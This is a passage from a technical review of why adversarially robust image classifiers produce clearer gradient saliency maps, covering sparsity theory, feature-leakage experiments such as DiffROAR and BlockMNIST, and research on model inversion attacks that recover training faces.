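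Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that score matching and adversarial training may have similar effects because both constrain gradients, but they leave testing this to later work. One problem with the conjecture is that adversarial training uses the cross-entropy loss, which does not change when the same function of the input is added to every logit. Adding such a function completely changes the model's implicit density of images, so adversarial training does not directly train the model to get that density right.

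The density and manifold explanations overlap. Bordt and colleagues prove that if images spread evenly around a low-dimensional manifold, matching the true density puts the gradient in the tangent space. But a gradient in the tangent space doesn't necessarily match the true density, because many directions within that space are unrelated to the density of a particular class.

### Sparse gradients

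Lunk and colleagues explain why the maps have few large entries. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and start from a version of adversarial training that uses the loss |f(x) − y|. If the network's output f always lies between 0 and 1, the worst loss within distance ε of an image from class 0 is

max f = f(x) + (max f − f(x))

For an image from class 1, it is

1 − min f = (1 − f(x)) + (f(x) − min f)

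In both cases, the first term is the ordinary loss and the second is how far the output can move in the wrong direction. Averaging the second term over the data and dividing by ε gives the nonlocal total variation, so adversarial training with this loss is exactly ordinary training plus ε times the total variation. When ε is small, the total variation is close to the average dual norm of the gradient, which is the l1 norm for max-norm attacks.

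An l1 penalty favours sparse gradients. Suppose the second pixel of every image is 0.9 times the first, and the score must rise by 1 when the first pixel rises by 1. The gradient with the smallest l2 norm is about (0.55, 0.50), so both pixels appear in the saliency map. The gradient with the smallest l1 norm is (1, 0), so only the first pixel appears.

The main theorem applies this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with the total-variation penalty and weight decay. As the numbers of training images and hidden units grow without limit, and ε and the strength of weight decay shrink to zero in a fixed proportion, at least a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such classifiers, this one minimises the average gradient norm plus a multiple of a measure of its complexity. Even a very weak attack can therefore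 affect the saliency maps, by influencing which of these equally accurate classifiers the networks approach.

The theorem's setting differs considerably from that of real image classifiers. It covers only two classes and shallow networks. For cross-entropy, it applies to a relative of adversarial training similar to TRADES, rather than to the usual method. It also requires the data to have positive density throughout the region considered, which excludes images confined to a thin manifold. Lunk and colleagues expect much of the theory to extend to several classes and some deeper networks.

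They tested the prediction on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each attack size, and on existing ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. Under max-norm adversarial training, the gradient's l1 norm fell and more of its entries lay below fixed thresholds. On CIFAR-10, this happened even with attacks so weak that accuracy hardly changed. But scaling down a gradient puts more of its entries below a fixed threshold even if its pattern stays the same. Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem because it uses the ratio of the l1 and l2 norms, which doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a constant. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the strength of max-norm training.

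The l1 explanation correctly predicts that neither weight decay nor l2 adversarial training increases Hoyer sparsity. But the robust model with the larger share of its map inside the box and the one with more of its gradient in the tangent space both had l2 training. Sparsity therefore probably explains an additional property of maps from max-norm training rather than the clearer maps of robust models in general.

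### Is a clear map a true one?

People often read a gradient map as a ranking of pixels by their importance to the classifier. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this reading with a method called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their logit gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, and another that keeps the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. Set all the other pixels to zero.
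3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means that the highly ranked pixels carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For standard models, the results depended on the dataset. Small fully connected networks gave positive results on photographs of house numbers, but did little better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the results were negative when the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Robust models gave mostly positive results on all four datasets, and training against larger attacks increased the difference. Gradients of the loss gave similar results.

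DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the class, because it may follow the outline of the object. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the relevant pixels in advance. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images.

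Standard and robust models both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so they were using the digit. Yet the standard models' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust models' maps highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard models' maps also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a standard model's gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

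Leakage can provably occur in a simplified setting where each example is divided into blocks and one block in the first half contains the signal. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient therefore identifies every block that could contain the signal, without showing which one does in a given example.

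A small example shows how robust training can remove the leakage. Take examples with five numbers, four of them zero and one equal to 1 or −1, which is also the class. The simplest classifier adds up the numbers. If the third is 1, the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and lowering every number by 0.2 reaches the boundary. A different classifier ignores small values:

F = Σ_i [ReLU(x_i − 0.35) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.35)]

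It gives the same labels, but its gradient is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and an attack must now change every number by 0.41. Ignoring slight changes in the empty positions makes the classifier more robust and the map clearer. Such changes also lead away from any valid example, so this case fits the off-manifold insensitivity explanation. In experiments on a similar dataset with ten numbers, Shah and colleagues found the same contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks.

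The gradient of the simple sum is correct, since lowering the first number does reduce the margin, even though that number contributed nothing to the original score. In a robust model, the pixels that most affect the score when changed slightly are more often the ones responsible for the label, because the model responds less to small changes in irrelevant parts of the image.

A clear saliency map is weak evidence that the loss gradient and the decision boundary agree. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction from the data manifold's tangent space gives a structured map unrelated to the classifier. An image may also contain a second object irrelevant to the label. Changes to that object can stay on the data manifold, so a map could highlight it and still look natural.

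An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret gives another reason for caution. They used the gradients of their four CIFAR-100 networks to choose unimportant pixels, replaced these with the image's average value and measured the standard network's accuracy. The standard network was more accurate when they chose the pixels using gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they used its own. This may be because the clearer maps highlight the object, which most classifiers need. A map can therefore do well on this kind of test even if it describes a different network from the one being tested.

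### Clear gradients and leaked training images

Recognisable gradients may also help an attacker recover private information. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face classifier tries to recreate the face of a person in its training data. The attacker uses a generator of realistic faces and follows the classifier's gradient to adjust the output until the classifier labels it as the chosen person. A separate classifier then tests whether the attack succeeded.

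Smith and colleagues studied which properties of a network predict the success of these attacks, using 48 networks that covered two face datasets, two architectures and 12 training methods, including adversarial training and several defences against inversion. They fitted a regression to the undefended networks and three of the defences, then tested it on the rest. With the standard attack, the network's accuracy with and without adversarial perturbations predicted leakage with a pseudo-R² of 0.598, where 1 is a perfect fit. Better attacks raised this to 0.655, and combining them with an adversarially trained judge raised it to 0.740.

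Gradient alignment predicted leakage much less well than robustness did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.244 on the networks used for fitting and 0.085 on the others. Alignment here is the agreement between the loss gradient and the directions in which the attacker's generator can change a face. It differs from alignment with the data manifold, and it depends on the path of a particular attack. Smith and colleagues think this dependence is one reason it predicts leakage poorly. The comparison also favours robustness somewhat, because the robustness regression includes ordinary accuracy, and a network that recognises few people can leak little about them.

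The appearance of a gradient map is an unreliable guide to leakage. The maps of the adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face, as did those of networks defended with NegLS. Against NegLS, the standard attack recovered only 10.5% of the people in one test, but a different loss and a larger step size raised that figure to 69.2%. The maps for another defence, Trap-MID, were sparse and looked much less like faces, yet the improved attack recovered 87.3%.

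The measured leakage from robust models depends on which judge is used. For one adversarially trained network, the standard judge recognised 43.0% of the recreated faces, while the adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended network, the standard judge recognised 82.3% and the adversarially trained judge 46.3%. Each judge may more easily recognise faces built from the kind of features it uses, and Smith and colleagues treat neither judge's results as ground truth.
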